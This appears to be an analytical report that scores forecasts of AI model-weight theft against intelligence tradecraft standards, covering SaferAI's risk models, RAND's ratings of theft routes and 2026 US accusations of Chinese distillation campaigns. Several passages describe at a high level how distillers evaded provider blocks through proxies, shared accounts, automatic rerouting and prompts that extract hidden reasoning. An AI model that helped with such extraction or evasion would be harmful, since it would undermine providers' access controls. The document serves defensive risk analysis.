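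A good forecast can lead people to prevent the event it describes. Suppose an adviser tells a lab that it has a 40% chance of having its model weights stolen this year. The board moves the weights to an isolated network, and nothing is stolen. The adviser gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 of a colleague who said 5%. Yet the adviser's estimate may have been correct when it was given, and it was more useful than the colleague's.

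Mandel and Barnes pointed out that analysts neither make policy nor intervene, whereas a doctor treats the patient and is unlikely to question the original forecast if the patient recovers. A lab's threat team is more like the doctor. It can give a conditional forecast, such as "40% if the lab keeps its present controls", but nobody can score that forecast if the lab changes its controls. Attackers may also adapt by moving from a lab that has improved its defences to another one.

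### A probability for every step

Some researchers have responded to the shortage of data by building models from experts' estimates. SaferAI, a research organisation, published two papers on this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often an attack starts, the chance that it succeeds and the harm it causes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

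Each of the nine models has four inputs: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. In an invented example, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $3 million in damage per success, so the expected damage is $6 million a year. If AI tools let each group make ten attempts and raised the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage would rise to $18 million.

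The researchers first use incident data and case studies to estimate these inputs for attackers who make little or no use of AI, splitting the chance of success into the steps of the attack. They then estimate how much AI adds. For one of the nine models, they asked nine cybersecurity experts to make estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. The experts estimated, for example, how likely a given attacker would be to complete a step with an AI system that could solve test problems of a certain difficulty. They gave ranges as well as best guesses. A computer then drew random values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

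For the other models, the researchers used language models instead of experts. On the one model that both estimated, the language models' probabilities were close to the experts', but they often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, and they were less uncertain. Agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the language models' estimates are accurate, because nobody knows whether the experts were right.

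In seven of the nine models, AI systems of the time increased the total risk. The increase came from all four inputs, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. However, Murray and his colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and there is little data on real harm from AI-assisted attacks to check the models against.

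The models help experts locate their disagreements. If two experts' estimates of the total differ threefold, they can see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about one step of the attack. Supporters of the approach cite a 1975 study, the first to estimate the probability of nuclear reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the US regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that small faults contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with small faults. The comparison is limited because engineers can test pumps and valves, which, unlike attackers, do not adapt to safety improvements.

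Critics of the method would rather give experts a full description of an AI system and ask them directly how much damage to expect. The experts can then allow for things the models leave out. For example, attackers may try harder once an attack proves profitable, and companies may spend more on defence once losses rise. The models also treat their inputs as independent, but correlation between steps can change the total a great deal, as the four-step example of a weight theft showed. And if experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, the models' results won't show that disagreement.

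The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question lets each expert imagine a different attack. Some older research on eliciting probabilities also favours breaking a question into parts. But the modellers had not compared the two approaches on this problem, and the earlier evidence on structured techniques is mixed, since judging the parts separately can inflate the total.

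Someone estimating the chance of weight theft can ask experts for both a direct estimate and a probability for each step. If the direct estimate is 15% and the steps multiply to 3%, the experts have probably left a route out of the steps or, in the direct estimate, overlooked how hard one step is. They should find out which before anyone reports a number. Ransomware would be a better subject than weight theft for testing which method is more accurate, because there are many attacks every year and victims usually know they have been hit.

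## RAND's ratings of weight-theft routes, tested against the standards

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues, lists 38 routes by which an attacker might get closer to a model's weights. It gives expert ratings, from 1 to 5, of how feasible each route is for five classes of attacking operation, for a total of 190 scores. ICD 203's nine tradecraft standards are a fair test of how far a reader can rely on these scores.

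RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts. Eight were senior information-security staff at leading AI companies, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six were government national-security staff who specialised in information security, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats.

The researchers first asked experts for scores. In later rounds they showed experts tentative scores and asked for corrections, and they ended with workshops where the experts could argue with each other. Some experts gave ranges or only comments, which could not be averaged, so the researchers describe the final scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion.

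### Five classes of operation

The five classes describe operations rather than organisations, so one intelligence service may run OC4 operations against most of its targets and OC5 operations against the few it cares about most. Each definition sets a rough upper limit on the attackers' resources.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
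| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, in a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
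| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State access built up over decades | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher, who have far less money and skill than a criminal group but much better access. RAND groups insiders with criminal groups because defending against either takes a similar investment. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

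### What a score measures

Experts had to score each attack by imagining one operation of the given class against an average technology company with only widely available security measures. If the attack targeted a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they had to assume the company had it. An attack counted as successful if it directly helped the thief towards the weights, even if other attacks had to follow.

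A note under the table gives a probability range for each score. The ranges fit the ICD 203 terms unevenly.

| Score | Chance of success | ICD 203 terms in that range | Cells with this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20% | almost no chance, very unlikely | 61 |
| 2 | 20–40% | unlikely | 37 |
| 3 | 40–60% | unlikely, roughly even chance, likely | 30 |
| 4 | 60–80% | likely | 31 |
| 5 | above 80% | very likely, almost certain | 31 |

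A rating of 3 could therefore correspond to any of three ICD 203 terms, and a rating of 1 could mean a one-in-six chance or a one-in-a-million chance.

The report gives inconsistent explanations of which attacker the score describes. In the note under the table, it is an arbitrary actor in the class, while in a separate box it is the most capable one. The difference matters most for OC3, which scores 3 for direct physical access to sensitive systems. That might be right for an employee with a pass but is surely too high for a gang on another continent. The box is the better guide because the researchers gave its definitions to the experts.

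None of the scores is the probability of a theft. OC5 scores 5 on 20 of the 38 routes, but success on a route may be only one step toward the weights, and the scores are for a company with weaker security than a leading lab should have. An OC5 operation can also last for years, whereas the working question allows twelve months. If an operation had a 90% chance of completing a step within three years, with the same chance in each year until it succeeded, its chance in the first year would be about 54%.

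Multiplying the scores does not give the probability of a theft either. Suppose two attacks each score 4, meaning a 60 to 80% chance of success, and the second is possible only after the first. Multiplying the ranges gives 36 to 64%. But RAND's score for the second attack already accounts for the attackers' ability to complete the steps before it, so the chance that both succeed may be 60 to 80%. Multiplying would then count the difficulty of the first attack twice.

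### Any score above 1 creates a requirement

RAND used the scores to help define five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of operation. Measures against a route start at the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1 on it. Extortion of employees, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 4 for OC3, so protection against it starts at SL3. The researchers then adjusted the levels with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

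| Class | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Routes above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 28 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OC2 | 23 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| OC3 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 11 | 2 | 29 |
| OC4 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 37 |
| OC5 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 20 | 38 |

OC3 adds the most routes, 14, many of which involve suppliers, physical access or recruiting staff. A lab that moves from SL2 to SL3 therefore has to defend against many attacks that its network engineers cannot stop alone. OC5 adds only military takeover, but the other 37 routes are much harder to block against an OC5 attacker.

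The rule requires a measure depending on which side of a 20% chance of success a route falls. An estimate of exactly 20% fits both a 1 and a 2, so it is unclear whether that estimate requires a measure. The wording also makes low scores sound safer than they are. RAND calls routes that score 1 "likely infeasible", but a route with a 15% chance of success would succeed about one time in seven.

A single cut-off also leaves more risk from frequent attackers than from rare ones, because each score covers a single operation and, as RAND warns, repeated attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. A lab using the rule would do better to estimate how many attempts to expect from each class of attacker and lower the cut-off for the classes that attack most often.

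### Good evidence for the routes, less for the scores

ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, and RAND does this well for its list of routes. An appendix gives real cases, and the vast majority of the routes have been used in actual attacks. RAND could include a route without public evidence if several experts testified that real but unpublished cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely to be used. Because RAND states this rule, readers can judge how much of the list rests on testimony. The cases come from other organisations and do not show that anyone used these routes against an AI lab.

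The sourcing is thinner for individual scores. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on estimates they thought were wrong. An expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or known nothing about the route. A score of 4 may therefore reflect two opinions or a dozen, and the table does not show which. Showing people a tentative score also tends to pull their answers towards it.

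The researchers disregarded any claim that existing evidence directly disputed, such as a claim that a class of attackers could not use a route that several of its members had used. This is sensible, but it removes low estimates more easily than high ones. A few documented attacks refute the claim that a class can't use a route, but a lack of known attacks doesn't refute the claim that it can do so easily, because attackers hide their successes.

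Under ICD 203, analysts should also keep information, assumptions and judgments apart. RAND states its assumptions about the victim, the attacker and success in one place, and puts the cases in an appendix. But each score combines three judgments: that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker would accept the cost and risk if the theft required it. Military takeover of a lab scores only 2 for OC5. The states in that class have armies, so the score presumably reflects reluctance, which could disappear quickly in a war. A lab that read the 2 as a limit on ability would not expect that change.

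### Divided opinion behind single numbers

RAND partly meets the standard on uncertainty. It gives a numerical range for every score but no confidence level for any cell, so a score based on hundreds of known attacks looks the same as one based on the memories of two former officials. Asterisks mark seven routes that the researchers thought could change very rapidly, but these show only that a score may go out of date, not how well the evidence supports it now.

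*Securing AI Model Weights* reports where the experts disagreed. Their opinions varied little on most digital attacks but a great deal on physical access, suppliers, human intelligence and unusual ways of reaching data. They agreed that the feasibility of attacks on AI systems themselves was very uncertain. They also agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, whose scores bear most directly on the working question.

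A single score hides this disagreement. Opinions varied particularly widely on side-channel attacks, which extract information from physical traces such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions. These attacks score 3 for OC5. That score would fit a group in which everyone saw an even chance, but it would also fit one in which half saw a 90% chance and half a 10% chance, even though nobody in that group held the view it represents. If everyone sees an even chance, a lab has to decide whether shielding its machines is worth the cost, but if the experts are split, it should first find out what one side knows that the other doesn't.

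Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should consider competing judgments as well as competing hypotheses about events. RAND mostly considers whether its scores understate the threat, and it gives several good reasons why they may. Attackers probably have routes that nobody in the field has discovered, known attacks are only a fraction of the real ones, and many national-security experts said that the public never learned of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about. A state that has already built its tools also pays much less for the next attack than an estimate of the full cost suggests.

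There is also an opposite case, which the researchers do not set out beside these reasons. The scores describe the most capable attacker in each class and a company with basic security, and the rule on disputed claims removes low estimates more easily than high ones. These choices suit a report about which defences to build, because overestimating an attacker is safer than underestimating one, but they make the scores less suitable as forecasts.

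### Use, clarity and accuracy

The report is strongest on relevance to its customers. A security team can look up the attacker it worries about, see which routes matter and find a set of measures. The table also meets the standard on visual information, since comparing 38 routes across five classes of attacker in prose would take many pages. However, the table makes every cell look equally well supported.

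The argument is clear apart from small slips. In the text, RAND counts eight routes that score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but the table has nine. The missing one may be military takeover, which scores above 1 only for OC5. The report gives less evidence on the standard about explaining changes in judgments. The researchers say they showed draft scores to the experts but not how much the experts' feedback changed them, so readers can't tell how much the process mattered.

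RAND made hard judgments, and some of its scores can be checked. Exploiting known flaws in software that a company has failed to update scores 4 for OC2, a 60 to 80% chance. Ten ordinary technology companies could each hire a tester for a few weeks on a $10,000 budget, and if the score is right, six to eight of the tests should succeed. If no more than two did, the score would almost certainly be too high, because that result has only about a 1% chance even if the true rate is 60%. Nobody can run such a test for OC5, so its scores, which are the least certain, are also the hardest to correct.

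### One cell in ICD 203 form

One route is "candidate placement", in which a state trains its own agent and helps her become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. RAND scores it 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. An ICD 203 version of the OC5 cell might read as follows, with all figures and source details invented for illustration.

> *If a leading state made the theft of one company's model weights a top priority, it would very likely (about 85%) get a trained agent hired into a job that brought it closer to the weights. The estimate covers one operation of up to three years against a technology company that screens applicants in the usual commercial way. It does not cover what the agent would have to do after being hired.*
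>
> *We have moderate confidence in this judgment. It relies mainly on eight experts, four of whom had investigated espionage for a government. Court records show that states have placed agents in government bodies, but we found few such cases at technology companies. Two experts mentioned classified cases that we could not examine.*
>
> *We assume that the company does not vet its staff as governments do for secret work. If it did, we would lower the estimate to about 50%.*
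>
> *Six experts put the chance at about 95%. Two put it at about 50%, because they expect a state to recruit an existing employee instead of risking a trained agent.*
>
> *We would raise our estimate if a court found that a foreign service had sent agents to apply for jobs at AI companies. We would lower it if several companies rechecked their recent hires to government standards and found no false histories. A rise in applicants whose past employers cannot confirm their records would suggest that such an operation was under way.*

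The assumption about vetting is what ICD 203 calls a linchpin, meaning that the argument fails without it. Because the assumption is stated, a lab that already vets its researchers thoroughly can see that the 85% does not apply to it, which it could not learn from the rating of 5 alone.

The rewritten cell also shows that the two dissenters may have misunderstood the question. RAND asked whether attackers would go ahead with a route "when necessary to steal model weights", but the dissenters seem to have considered whether a state would prefer a different route. If the analysts asked them again and they moved to 95%, the group would agree and the average would rise from 84% to 95%. If they did not move, readers would know that the disagreement was about how much risk the state would accept, which more evidence about hiring would not settle.

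### Doing this 190 times

The rewritten cell runs to well over 200 words, and at that length the whole table would be about 45,000 words, which few people would read. If each cell took an analyst six hours, the table would take 1,140 hours, or more than half a working year. Eight experts each spending 15 minutes on every cell would add a combined 380 hours. Analysts would also have to repeat much of the work as attackers' tools changed.

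The researchers could get most of the benefit with less work by adding the number of experts and the range of their scores to each cell, which might then read "5 (range 3–5, eight experts)". This would be easy if they had recorded the answers by cell, and it would show readers where the experts disagreed.

Full written judgments are worth the effort only where they could change a decision. For a lab preparing for criminal groups and insiders (OC3), that means the 19 routes that score 1 or 2, because a small change in some of those scores would add or remove a requirement. A lab preparing for OC5 gains little from refining the OC5 scores, since all 38 routes score above 1. It would learn more from one written judgment about a whole operation against its own defences, followed by separate judgments on the few steps that most affect the result.

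### Later ratings, for ideas instead of weights

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and design methods that improve AI systems, which a thief would not get simply by copying a finished model. It keeps the definitions of OC1 to OC5 unchanged and is presented as an extension of the framework, not a replacement. The 2024 scores therefore remain the starting point for judging the theft of weights. A June 2024 revision of the original report added acknowledgements, corrected the formatting and expanded an appendix.

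The newer report is relevant to the working question because it adds another alternative to stealing weights, which is obtaining better training methods. Stolen weights provide one ready-to-use model, while a better training method can improve every model a state builds afterwards, provided it has enough chips, data and engineers. Some insights can also be passed on in a short conversation, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. A well-equipped state might reasonably prefer the method, though one short of engineers might prefer the weights.

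The researchers held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, with ten experts in person and ten others taking part remotely. Eight experts also gave longer interviews. The researchers identified 44 routes, of which they count 38 as inherited from the 2024 framework and six as new, including casual conversations that draw secrets out of researchers and the knowledge that former employees carry away. The 38 inherited routes don't exactly match the original 38, because the newer list leaves out distillation and password guessing, for instance, and adds leaks through AI coding assistants.

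The scores are not directly comparable either, although both reports use a scale of 1 to 5. In the newer study, the experts answered yes or no on whether a route was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to the five-point scale. If the conversion follows the share of experts who said yes, a 5 means that nearly all of them thought the route feasible. A route that all 20 experts gave a 50% chance of success and called feasible would then get a 5 on the newer scale and a 3 on the older one.

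Apparent changes between the two studies are hard to interpret. In 2024, attacks through outside code that a company builds into its own software scored 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. In the newer study, software supply-chain attacks scored highly for every class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the high scores to how easily attackers can exploit the open-source software that most AI development depends on. The threat may have grown, but the scores may also be higher because insights are easier to steal than weights and because the newer study used yes-or-no answers. Under ICD 203, analysts who publish a second judgment like this should tell readers how much each explanation contributes.

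The newer report describes one disagreement better. Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections, such as shielded rooms, were worth the cost, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. Knowing the experts' backgrounds helps a reader weigh their views. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that the others have never seen, or they may be used to organisations that put secrecy ahead of almost everything else.

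Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the results in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop, and the weight ratings date from 2024. The 2024 row that most needs review is probably the one for finding and exploiting software flaws unknown to the vendor. It scores 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2 and has no asterisk, although AI systems have since become much better at this work. If a new panel raised the OC1 score to 2, protection against such flaws would move from SL2 to SL1, and every lab that uses the framework would need it.

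## Public assessments of threats to AI companies, 2025 and 2026

RAND's experts scored what attackers could do to a hypothetical average company. Governments and AI companies have also published judgments about what attackers have actually done. The most detailed of these judgments appeared on 8 September 2026, when three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. The agencies were the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

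In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that the companies got round American labs' restrictions on Chinese customers by using "transfer stations", proxies that forward requests and hide their origin. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one.

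SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that, according to the advisory, DeepSeek also prompted models to narrate their reasoning step by step. Providers try to prevent this because another model trained on the reasoning learns a method as well as an answer.

The allegations all concern text the models generated, and the agencies did not accuse the six companies of copying weights. The answer to the working question is therefore still "no" even if every allegation is true.

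### Whether ICD 203 governs the advisory

ICD 203 probably does not govern the advisory as a whole. NSA and the FBI's intelligence elements belong to the intelligence community, but CISA does not. The directive covers analytic products, while the advisory is largely technical guidance for companies, the kind NSA issues under its separate cybersecurity mission.

The agencies' judgment about what the Chinese government knew is still ordinary intelligence analysis, because network logs cannot settle that question. If the judgment came from a finished intelligence report, the directive applied to that report. The published version could have omitted the source notes and still included a confidence level and a sentence of explanation.

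An earlier advisory from the same three agencies, published in February 2024, included both a confidence level and an alternative explanation. CISA's *China State-Sponsored Cyber Threat* lists the advisory, in which the agencies "assess" that Chinese state hackers were positioning themselves inside American critical infrastructure to attack it in a crisis. In the full text, the agencies expressed high confidence in this judgment and explained that they had rejected ordinary espionage as the motive because the hackers' choice of targets did not fit it.

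### What Beijing "likely" knew

The 2026 advisory uses the word "likely" twice in its account of the campaigns. It describes the companies as acting "likely with Chinese government awareness" and, two pages later, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". On the ICD 203 scale, "likely" means a 55–80% chance. Neither sentence gives a confidence level or specifies which officials knew, what they knew or when.

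Whether "likely" is the right term for Chinese officials' awareness depends heavily on the date. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on February 23, 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House followed in April with a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns. After that, any Chinese official who followed the news was aware of the matter, so "likely" is far too low for awareness in this weak sense. It is harder to judge whether somebody in government knew in late 2024 that DeepSeek was running a campaign, and the 55–80% that "likely" denotes could be too high.

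The chance that officials knew about every campaign also depends on the number of companies. If there was an 80% chance that they knew about each campaign, and the six cases were independent, the chance that they knew about all six would be about 26%. The cases are probably not independent, because a ministry that keeps watch on one large AI developer is likely to watch the others. A reader also cannot tell whether the agencies meant the industry in general or every company on the list.

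SecureWorld noted that the agencies inferred government awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* made the same distinction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* was less careful. It reported that the agencies said Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the distillation, which is a stronger claim than awareness because a government can know about something and do nothing.

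Whether a state organises its companies' distillation of American models or merely knows about it matters when assessing the risk of weight theft. A state that organises it has shown that it will spend effort and take diplomatic risks to get the models' abilities, while mere knowledge is little evidence of whether its intelligence services would mount an operation of their own.

### From "large" to "the critical core"

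The agencies' boldest judgment is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' model development and not a supplement to it. They wrote that the scale and sophistication of the campaigns "indicate" this, but the evidence they gave for this inference does not justify such strong wording.

In the technical report on its V3 model, which the agencies cite on another point, DeepSeek said it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. However, a share of tokens is a poor measure of importance, because a small set of good examples can matter a great deal late in training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 model to teach several smaller models to reason. The token count alone therefore does not show whether a few billion distilled tokens would be decisive or marginal.

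Sophistication is also weak evidence that a company depends on distillation. A company that depended on it would build a reliable system for it, but so would a rich company that found it merely useful. Suppose the first company is 90% likely to have such a system and the second 60%. Finding one then raises the odds of "core" over "supplement" by only half. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the agencies as arguing that techniques missing from a standard catalogue of attacks on AI systems demonstrate "significant organizational investment". That is reasonable, but investment in distillation does not show how much a company invests in everything else.

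A later congressional report contains evidence against the strongest form of the claim. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in November 2026 that a US developer had found the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, about as good at building cyber exploits as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release, so Zhipu could not easily have learned the skill from that model's answers. Zhipu may have learned much of it from other American models, but it is presumably also doing a good deal of its own work.

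The best test of how much distillation helps a model would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies can do. Outsiders could look for weaker signs, such as whether a Chinese model improves at particular skills shortly after an American model with those skills goes on sale.

### Dates that do not fit

The advisory is persuasive because the agencies listed the American models that each company had used. Some of the lists contain mistakes that a reader can find without classified information.

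The agencies wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At most three of the 12 were available by then (GPT-4, GPT-4o and "GPT-4 Mini", if the agencies meant GPT-4o mini). Two of the others, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and at the end of September 2025, after the stated period.

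The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025. That would explain most of the list but not the end date. It would also weaken the implication that the two models that made DeepSeek famous depended on answers from these 12.

Two of the 18 entries on Moonshot's list, "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and its nickname "Nano Banana", are the same Google model. The duplicate suggests that the agencies combined lists from several providers or resellers without reconciling the names. Another entry is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that does not forbid training on its output, so using it was not theft on any reading.

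These errors do not clear the companies. The lists probably contain many correct entries, and a wrong date matters little if the logs support the agencies' claims. But readers cannot see the logs, so errors in the parts they can check are the best available evidence of how carefully the rest was prepared.

The agencies were also a little unfair about DeepSeek's training cost. They called the published figure of $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Many commentators did misread the figure, but DeepSeek had stated beside it that the amount covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

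### Other customers of the same proxies

An analyst judging whether traffic shows distillation has to consider who else would produce it. According to Lawfare, the customers for fake identities and transfer stations include professors, students, software developers, hobbyists and resellers. They face the same ban as the AI companies and get around it in the same ways. The agencies themselves mentioned that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work.

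The table sets some of the signs described in the advisory against other explanations.

| Sign in the traffic | Why distillation would cause it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests arrive through a transfer station | Chinese companies cannot buy access directly | Other Chinese customers cannot either |
| Accounts share registration or payment details | One company buys in bulk | A reseller buys in bulk |
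| An account is busy day and night | Software sends questions continuously | Many people share the account, or a programming agent runs overnight |
| Up to millions of queries on one topic | The company wants complete coverage of a skill | A business is processing one type of document |
| Prompts ask the model to narrate hidden reasoning | Reasoning is valuable training data | Curious users and safety researchers, in small numbers |

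The reasoning prompts are by far the most diagnostic item. The top three rows are weak indicators of purpose, and they tend to occur together when a reseller shares accounts among customers, so an analyst should not count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

A provider that relies on weak signs will accuse many innocent customers. Suppose 5% of the accounts coming through proxies belong to distillers, and a sign appears in 80% of those accounts and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 accounts, the sign would appear in 40 that belong to distillers and 95 that don't, so only about 30% of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers.

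These errors matter because the agencies advised providers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way to know. Providers have reason to keep the change secret, because a distiller who notices it will switch accounts. They could limit the harm by requiring a highly diagnostic sign before degrading anyone's answers.

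### Beijing's reply

The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation baseless and without legal basis, as translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the US claims a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

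A government would deny the charge whether or not it was true, so the denial itself is almost worthless as evidence. Its content is a little more useful, because the ministry disputed the alleged scale and illegality and defended distillation as normal, which would be an odd response if the companies had not distilled American models at all.

The charge of double standards is partly right, since American companies do build on Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, based its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026). But Moonshot published those weights for others to use, whereas the American labs forbid the distillation the agencies describe. The dispute is therefore largely about permission, which a probability scale cannot resolve. Analysts who write "malicious distillation" mix a moral judgment into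 a description of what happened. Under ICD 203's third tradecraft standard, they should keep the two separate.

### How the wording changed

US officials and companies had been making versions of this accusation for more than a year. PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security* reported the Select Committee on China's April 2025 conclusion, and the news site The Slop described Anthropic's February 2026 attribution. In a July release about their joint investigation, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee relayed a statement by the White House science director.

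| Date | Who made the claim | Claim | How they qualified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | House Select Committee on China | DeepSeek used unlawful techniques to copy US models | "highly likely" |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran campaigns against Claude | "high confidence" |
| July 2026 | White House science director | Moonshot ran a covert platform for distilling US models | "may have" |
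| September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | All six companies distilled US models | not qualified |
| November 2026 | Two House committees | Major Chinese developers used proxies and fraudulent accounts | federal investigations "have found" |

"Highly likely" is not an ICD 203 term, but it is on the British scale, where it means about 80–90%. "May have" gives no usable probability, and the July wording is the committees' paraphrase, so the science director may have been firmer. About seven weeks later, the agencies stated as fact that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale. They may have received new evidence or decided the existing evidence was enough. An intelligence analyst who changed a judgment that much would have to explain the change, but the assessments in the table come from different bodies, and no rule requires one body to explain why its judgment differs from another's.

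The later claims are also not independent of the earlier ones. By September Anthropic had publicly accused four of the six companies, having added Alibaba in the spring. SecureWorld noted that the agencies cited industry disclosures as evidence of how the proxy networks operate. It also reported that, according to the advisory, MiniMax had redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic had reported this itself in February. (Paganini attributes the episode to Moonshot, probably by mistake.) The House committees then listed the advisory among their sources.

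Axios reported that OpenAI had made similar accusations. This is some corroboration, because OpenAI has its own logs and a flaw in Anthropic's logs would not mislead both companies. The NSA may also have intercepted communications that would settle the matter. It is reasonable to believe that several of the six companies distilled American models, but the five rows do not count as five confirmations.

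### A classified annex and an untestable finding

The House report came out on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation. It describes its sources better than the agencies did theirs. It names the three American companies that answered questions and supplied records (Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash), and it mentions classified briefings, closed discussions with federal agencies and consultations with AI developers. The companies' records are good evidence of why American businesses choose Chinese models, the subject of most of the report, but much weaker evidence of how Chinese companies built those models.

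The report ends with a classified annex. The annex could hold evidence that would convince a skeptic, but its existence should not make a public reader more confident in the findings, because the committees would probably have added one whether the secret evidence was strong or merely suggestive. It would help if the committees marked the public findings that depend on the annex, as analysts do when they write that a judgment rests on reporting they cannot release.

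Congress does not work under ICD 203, and the chairmen made stronger claims in the foreword than the agencies had. In September the agencies had written that Beijing was likely aware of what the companies were doing. The chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap", which drops the "likely" and attributes the activity to the government itself. They also called the spread of free Chinese models a deliberate, state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent. They had evidence for part of this, including a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. But seeking influence is not quite the same as seeking dependence, and they took the idea of dependence partly from researchers at a state academy, who may not speak for the government.

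ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 was more careful on a related point. It judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. "Almost certainly" means a probability of 95–99%, and the judgment gives a target date for the strategy.

The finding on security risks is the weakest in the House report. The committees wrote that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. Uren called this part "a bit handwavy" and thought it was probably true of any AI system. A clean test result also would not refute the claim as worded, because a model with undetectable flaws would produce the same result. The committees could have fixed this by naming a test that would count as evidence, such as whether specialists searching models' internals find more hidden triggers in Chinese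 models than in American ones.

### Companies that say "high confidence"

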